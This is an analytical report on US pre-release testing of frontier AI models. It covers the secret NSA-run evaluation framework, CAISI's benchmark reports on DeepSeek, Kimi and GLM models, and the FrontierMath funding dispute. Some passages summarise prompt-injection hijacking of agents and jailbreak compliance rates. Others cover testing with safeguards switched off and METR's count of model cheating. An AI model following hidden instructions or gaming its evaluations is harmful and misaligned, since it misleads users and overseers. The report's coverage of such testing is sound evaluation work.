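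The classified benchmark played no reported part in this decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces it to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its technical abilities. In Transformer's account, though, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among business leaders and people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI may have known more about the model than anyone else in the government, but it had little effect on the decision.

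Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and later lifted the controls.

OpenAI was next. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone until the government asked it not to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, after a 13-day delay.

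Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). So within six weeks of the export controls, the government had intervened in some way in new models from all three leading American developers, and the framework meant to govern such dealings did not yet exist.

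### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed these three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies get the details.

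What the public knows about the contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collects the main points:

- The framework covers closed models if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that the government had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.
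- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The developer's own employees may face limits on using it.

If the developer's staff cannot freely use the model for 30 days, the developer's usual lead in knowledge over the tester could narrow. The limits would also reduce the risk that a company uses a dangerous system internally before anyone outside has checked it.

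Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the scheme has (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first release was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

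In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and had to list them without revealing their contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which is more informative than the blacked-out pages:

| Record | Length | What the list reveals |
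|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework, 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | Withheld partly on national security grounds |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | The only record the government cites on the scheme's legal authority |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | Names of partners cleared for early access to a covered model |

The messages to companies are the best evidence that part of the scheme is running. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which fits OpenAI's account, although the list does not name the model. The government also said it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Officials therefore hold commercial information on who wants the most powerful models and technical information on what those models can do. Either kind of information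 would be valuable to a rival company or an investor.

The government's reasons for withholding the document have shifted. In August a White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It might have classified the document in between, or the official might have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

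By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent director and had not resumed its reports on models, though NIST continues to issue general guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the government had recently asked the unit's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the findings, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the unit more prominence and money. A bill in Congress would give the unit a legal basis and up to $20 million a year, but would not require anyone to follow its advice.

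### The NSA as judge and customer

The NSA helps decide which models are dangerous and also wants them for its own work. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security testing. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

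The NSA probably uses frontier models. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. David Imbordino, the NSA's head of cybersecurity, has said the agency is looking at using AI to sort through the data it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

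None of this shows that the NSA used its test access for operations. Defense One describes special arrangements between the agency and Anthropic, which are a separate route to the model. A presidential directive in June had also required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, so the NSA had an open mandate to acquire models and no obvious need to obtain them through the testing programme.

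Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls, which also suggests that they were not using a copy the government held for testing. A dispute over Anthropic's right to supply the model would probably not have cut off access to such a copy.

| Activity | Evidence for it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| NSA tests models before release | The order provides for it and gives the NSA's director the decision on coverage | Which unreleased models, if any, the NSA has received |
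| NSA uses models in its own work | Officials' statements and the New York Times report on Mythos | The terms, and which versions it uses |
| NSA uses test access for its own operations | None | Whether the framework's terms on use forbid it |

Even so, the NSA's double role builds conflicts of interest into the arrangement. A low threshold would bring in more models for early inspection, including some the NSA might like to use. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA's defenders want it repaired, but its hackers may gain more if foreign users stay exposed. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse responsible for getting such flaws repaired. There is no report that the agency has exploited these conflicts.

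A developer might also reasonably have the less dramatic worry that testing a model will give the government an advantage in buying it. The officials who test a model learn exactly where it is strong and how to get the best out of it. They would find it hard to forget this if colleagues later negotiated to buy the model or chose between it and a competitor's product. Kosiba said that people at the NSA will always check that the agency's use of AI complies with surveillance law. Those checks protect the people whose communications the NSA intercepts, but they do not keep testing separate from purchasing.

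### Why let intelligence agencies look first?

Models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software faster than anyone can repair them, so the roughly 150 organisations that got Mythos Preview early had a head start on repairs. A government that knows a model's capabilities before release can give military networks, hospitals and water systems the same head start, and it can reach organisations that are not customers of any AI company.

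The NSA is also unusually well placed to judge hacking ability. It knows how foreign states attack networks, and a classified test could include real systems and unpublished flaws that a public benchmark could not. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish again, calls the NSA's expertise "world-class" and would like the two bodies to work together. He also mentions the danger that foreign states will steal American models or tamper with their training data. An intelligence agency has more experience countering such threats than a standards office does.

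These arguments support early access for the NSA more strongly than they support putting it in charge. In May, the James Madison Institute described an alternative proposed by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would give CAISI a few weeks with any model that had materially new abilities, and the government would use existing channels to coordinate its response. The NSA could still help with testing, since CAISI's agreements already allowed other agencies to do so. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argues that the work belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

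On the other hand, a poorly funded civilian unit with no permanent director would struggle to do the job alone. It had also failed to get its views heard in June, when they mattered. Supporters of the NSA's role could fairly argue that the government's most capable and best-connected hackers should not have to wait for its smallest testing unit to invite them.

### One agency, a secret standard and no appeal

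In October Mingyan Liu criticised the scheme for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and apply it. Liu's Federation of American Scientists paper, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that no outside party with the right expertise can catch the agency's mistakes, and recommends independent assessors. The order does provide a check on careless decisions, because it makes three departments responsible for the benchmark and requires the NSA's director to consult several other officials. But all these people work for the president, and the director does not have to take their advice.

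Mistakes are likely even if everyone acts in good faith. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A classified benchmark involves similar choices, and outside researchers cannot see which ones the NSA made or try the alternatives.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that the designation is compulsory. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote on the day of the order. A developer cannot see the benchmark or challenge the result. The label has no legal consequences under the order, so there is arguably nothing to appeal. That argument was more persuasive on 2 June than ten days later, after the government had shown that it would use other powers to take a model off the market.

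Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that the government should hide details that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluation. Without them, people can suspect that a model passed or failed because of its maker's relationship with the White House. The suspicion has some basis in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on military uses of its models, so the government was judging the products of a company it was fighting in court. Even so, no public evidence shows that anyone altered a test result or cleared a partner as a political favour.

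### Licensing in practice?

Clause (c) states that the order does not authorise a licensing system, in which a company needs the government's permission before it can sell its product. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government has created one anyway. The export controls showed developers what could happen to them, OpenAI then agreed to a request it disliked, and its public release came only after reported approval. Conner adds that the government sets the secret standard and helps choose who gets early access. Together, these powers amount to control over a launch, even if each step has a different legal basis or none.

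Critics from the other side of politics agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy.

Just Security replies that the order cites no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, so the courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it. This is convincing about the order, but it doesn't account for how the government applied pressure. The Commerce Department used existing export control law to take Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI agreed to wait when asked, so there was nothing for a court to block in its case.

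A better defence is that two emergency interventions do not make a permanent system. The Mythos models posed an unusual danger. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. The framework came later and may have been meant to replace improvised decisions with predictable ones.

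"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what OpenAI and Anthropic faced in June and July 2026, but it is harder to say whether it describes the framework that followed. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. White House officials had by then asked for such a restriction on AISI and reportedly dropped it, which suggests that those who knew the rules could still negotiate them. The framework's voluntary status would be tested if a developer declined to share a covered model and still released it on schedule.

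## American government tests of Chinese models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot stop a government from testing it. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three of China's leading AI companies, all publish weights, so CAISI can evaluate their models without an agreement. No contract limits what CAISI may report. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

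CAISI runs DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own cloud servers, so neither company sees the questions. It accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, where the questions could leak.

### The first two reports

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

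The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An attacker can hijack an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as email to carry out tasks, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. These results would matter to a business choosing a model, but a leaderboard that ranks models by ability would not include them.

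That December, CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On one mathematics benchmark, Kimi beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also measured how far the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points, and got about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Anyone who tested the model only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

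### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks. Seven benchmarks were public. CAISI built the eighth, PortBench, and keeps it secret. PortBench tests how well a model can rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The ninth was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation calls "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

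| Benchmark | Field | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | Secret | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
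| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's own technical report suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks but was far behind on PortBench, the ARC puzzles and hacking.

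V4 may simply be better at exam questions than at long practical tasks. GPT-5.4 mini also had high exam scores and low scores on hacking and PortBench. V4's exam scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it on the public questions, because the hacking benchmark is public too, and V4 did badly on it.

CAISI compared the cost of running V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered comparable in both ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more. The V4 report contained no hijacking or jailbreak results, although CAISI later tested V4's security as a comparison for another Chinese model.

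### How scores become months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method inspired by Item Response Theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 makes its odds of solving a task about 14 times as high. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

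The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4's score with those of earlier American models. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. V4's 28-point margin of error would then equal only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more, since it accounts for the difference between DeepSeek's two-month gap and CAISI's eight-month one. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against picking the least flattering ones. Its weighting still probably lengthened the gap, because each of the five fields counts equally. The three mathematics benchmarks on which V4 did well count as one field, while hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 was far behind, count as two fields with one benchmark each. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

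### Did CAISI use its access to restricted models?

The V4 report compared only models already public. For its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. It also ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off.

GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Readers of public leaderboards could not have made that comparison, because it required access to a secret test and a restricted model. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

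Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but Anthropic had announced the model three months earlier. All the comparison models that CAISI named had already been announced. In July, a later report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5, but the written findings do not name them, so it is less clear whether they had all been announced.

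Testing with the safeguards switched off overstates the gap for an attacker. A criminal who buys access to GPT-5.5 is subject to its filters, but can download GLM-5.2 and run it without any. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, but CAISI's automated attack system needed fewer attempts to hijack it than to hijack the American models.

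### A government grading its rivals

CAISI has a stake in these results. In 2025 the Department of Commerce told it to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to promote American products, saying it was clear that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This gives CAISI's staff a reason to choose tests that Chinese models fail. The test of Communist Party talking points, for instance, was likely to favour the American models. None of this is evidence that the staff altered any scores.

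CAISI's findings are less one-sided than Lutnick's remarks. It reported that V4 was often cheaper than its American equivalent, that Kimi beat GPT-5 at some mathematics, and that GLM-5.2 had improved on the security weaknesses of earlier Chinese models. If CAISI had wanted only to advertise American AI, it could have left these results out.

Independent estimates are a better check. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

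| Source | Model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks the company chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
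| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 is the longest in the table and twice Epoch's average from the same month, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and averaged over several months, while CAISI estimated how far a single Chinese model lagged behind American ones.

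Individual models can also lag by more than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on that index.

CAISI's July estimate of the American lead in hacking was at the low end of AISI's range and below Epoch's later figure. Hacking is the field most relevant to national security, so CAISI would have had the most reason to exaggerate the lead there. CAISI was also less critical of GLM-5.2's safeguards than SaferAI, a non-profit. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The comparisons suggest that CAISI's choices may have inflated the V4 estimate, but they do not show a consistent bias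 against Chinese models.

### What outsiders can check

CAISI's defenders can also point out that it publishes its formula, model settings and computing budgets. Anyone with enough hardware can download V4 and repeat the seven public tests. CAISI itself reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set up the model correctly. Setup can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A hostile tester could have left the prompt out, but an outsider could have caught the omission.

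Outsiders cannot repeat the tests that depend on CAISI's informational advantage, because they do not have PortBench, the private hijacking test or American models without safeguards. PortBench produced one of the widest gaps between V4 and Opus 4.6. CAISI could let a trusted outside group rerun PortBench without publishing it, which would remove much of the suspicion.

### Publication after the June halt

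CAISI resumed its reports on Chinese models within six weeks of the halt in June. It completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August.

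The same list includes no new evaluation devoted to an American model, so the silence since June concerns only American models. The Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models may explain this difference. The difference also strengthens the objection about CAISI's stake, because the public now gets full reports on the weaknesses of Chinese products, while American models appear only as comparisons.

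If the reports on Chinese models stopped again, other testers could replace much of the work. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found the same model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

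None of these groups could easily replace CAISI's secret tests or its comparisons to restricted American models. Businesses would also lose a free source of security advice about models that many of them use. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report that September. The government could keep testing the models and not share the results.

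## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by one of the companies it measures

CAISI had an interest in the results of its secret tests, but the companies it tested did not own the questions. One of those companies, OpenAI, did own the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had many of the answers when it announced a record score that December. The public learned about the funding on the day of the announcement and about OpenAI's access a month later.

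### What Epoch AI built

More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems in fields from number theory to category theory. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and software marks the answer right or wrong.

The software checks only the final answer, so a leaked answer would be enough for full marks. Epoch AI used only "new and unpublished" problems to keep the answers out of training data (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or write them in shared online editors. Models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

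### How the funding came to light

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, providing money and technical expertise. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI.

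On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nothing in the sentence indicated that OpenAI had the questions.

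In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the mathematicians had not known who was paying for the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in reply and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. By 24 January Epoch AI had published the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI.

### What OpenAI received

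OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had access to every question and to the solutions for all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it could not show the material to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

Epoch AI's staff gave conflicting accounts of the held-out set. Besiroglu described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI", while Elliot Glazer, the group's lead mathematician, said it was still in development. According to the published terms, the set was indeed unfinished, and OpenAI would see the questions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI had no finished set of unseen problems to check it with. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not yet vouch for it.

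OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the 50 problems were not a real held-out set. He reasoned that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, while its competitors could not. The terms did allow this. For the harder problems it wrote next, Epoch AI withheld some of the questions from OpenAI as well as the answers.

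Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. That was only half right.

### Why o3 later scored 10%

Epoch AI tested o3 after its public release and published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems, well under half of OpenAI's figure.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons. OpenAI might have built better software around the model, it might have given the model more computing power, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI's limit on computing power was probably important. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models increasingly exceeded the old one.

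The two tests also used different models. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, had tested the December version, which it calls o3-preview and which scored 76% on an early set of the puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with no limit. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the foundation as saying that every released version of o3 used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

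OpenAI had disclosed some of this. At the launch, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later one. But customers never got the system that produced the headline score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists GPT-5 as the best model under Epoch AI's conditions in September 2025, with 24.83%. That was still slightly below the score OpenAI had announced nine months earlier, in December.

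Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". The gap between the developer's figure and the independent one was unusually large. When Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on the science benchmark GPQA with its own results, most matched closely. However, the evidence that OpenAI cheated is much weaker than the evidence that it chose flattering settings.

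### What OpenAI could gain from the questions

The most serious suspicion was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied this, saying the company downloaded FrontierMath long after fixing o3's training data. The low score in April also counts against the suspicion. If o3 had memorised the answers, it would not have needed much computing power to repeat them, and the released version should have scored higher than 10%.

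Later models allow a more direct check, because Epoch AI can compare their scores on problems whose answers OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. In 2025 Epoch AI added 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. OpenAI paid for both sets. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the terms of access and GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems, excluding the 12 public ones.

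| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has question and answer | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has only the question | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the answers | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems where OpenAI had the answers, as it would if it had trained on them. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the answers for 20 problems, the model did much worse on the problems OpenAI had than on those 20. Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern on Tier 4. Of the eight problems it solved at least once, five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

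The 20 unseen problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from training on the others. But OpenAI's models clearly do not depend on leaked answers for most of their success.

A company can also use a test without training on it. During development, engineers produce many versions of a model and have to decide which to pursue. A hard test with reliable answers helps them choose, and OpenAI could run its copy as often as it liked, while competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test them. (Picking the best of many scores can also inflate the published result, a central complaint about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.)

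McAleese denied this too, saying that OpenAI looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after it had chosen the version to announce. This is plausible, since OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after the benchmark launched. But the denial covered only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has now had the problems for about two years.

A held-out set cannot show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between versions of a model. The version that did best on FrontierMath would probably be better at mathematics in general, so it would also do better on the held-out problems. Because the scores would look the same either way, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word.

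Because OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and helped develop them, it also knew their subjects, difficulty and answer format before its competitors did. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed its training as a result. The knowledge probably had modest value, because every leading developer already wanted its models to be good at mathematics.

OpenAI used its access for publicity. It could test o3 itself and choose when to announce the result, and few people knew at the time that it had paid for the benchmark. Google or Anthropic would have had to ask Epoch AI to run the problems.

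Glazer argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about the result. Romer replied that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to last until the company telling it has won. Romer's argument is a good reason to want independent tests, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied.

### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch AI told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI company was helping to pay for the work, and it did not name the company. According to a LessWrong post summarised by The Decoder, most contributors believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI was passing the problems to an AI company, although the contributors had taken care to keep them away from such companies.

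The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu wrote, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent." But Epoch AI acknowledges that it could still have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. Some might have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known they were working for a commercial developer.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such agreements itself. By February 2025 its funding page included a similar commitment. Epoch AI has since followed this policy. The FrontierMath pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4, with no non-disclosure agreement and no xAI control over publication. It published Grok 4's Tier 4 score of 2%,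 which was partly due to technical failures.

Epoch AI has commercial interests of its own. Its *Work with our experts* offers market forecasts and analysis of new models, and lists the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater as current or former clients. In a statement reproduced by the funding site Granted AI, Epoch AI says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It also tested GPT-5.4 before release, so it could learn how good an unreleased model was while owning shares whose price might depend on the answer. There is no sign that it has traded on such knowledge or sold it.

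### FrontierMath in 2026

Keeping the problems secret from developers also hid them from mathematicians who might have spotted mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some earlier models had probably lost marks for correct answers.

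Errors of this kind can also help detect cheating, because a model that repeats a wrong answer from the secret key has probably seen the key. Epoch AI had misstated one public problem, and several models correctly answered the question as written instead of giving the answer Epoch AI had intended.

Epoch AI has found ways to test OpenAI's competitors without giving them the questions. When it tested Google's "AI co-mathematician" on Tier 4, its own staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. This procedure keeps the problems from Google but doesn't remove OpenAI's head start.

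By September the best models were close to the maximum score on the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI has only some of those problems, so Epoch AI probably ran at least part of the test.

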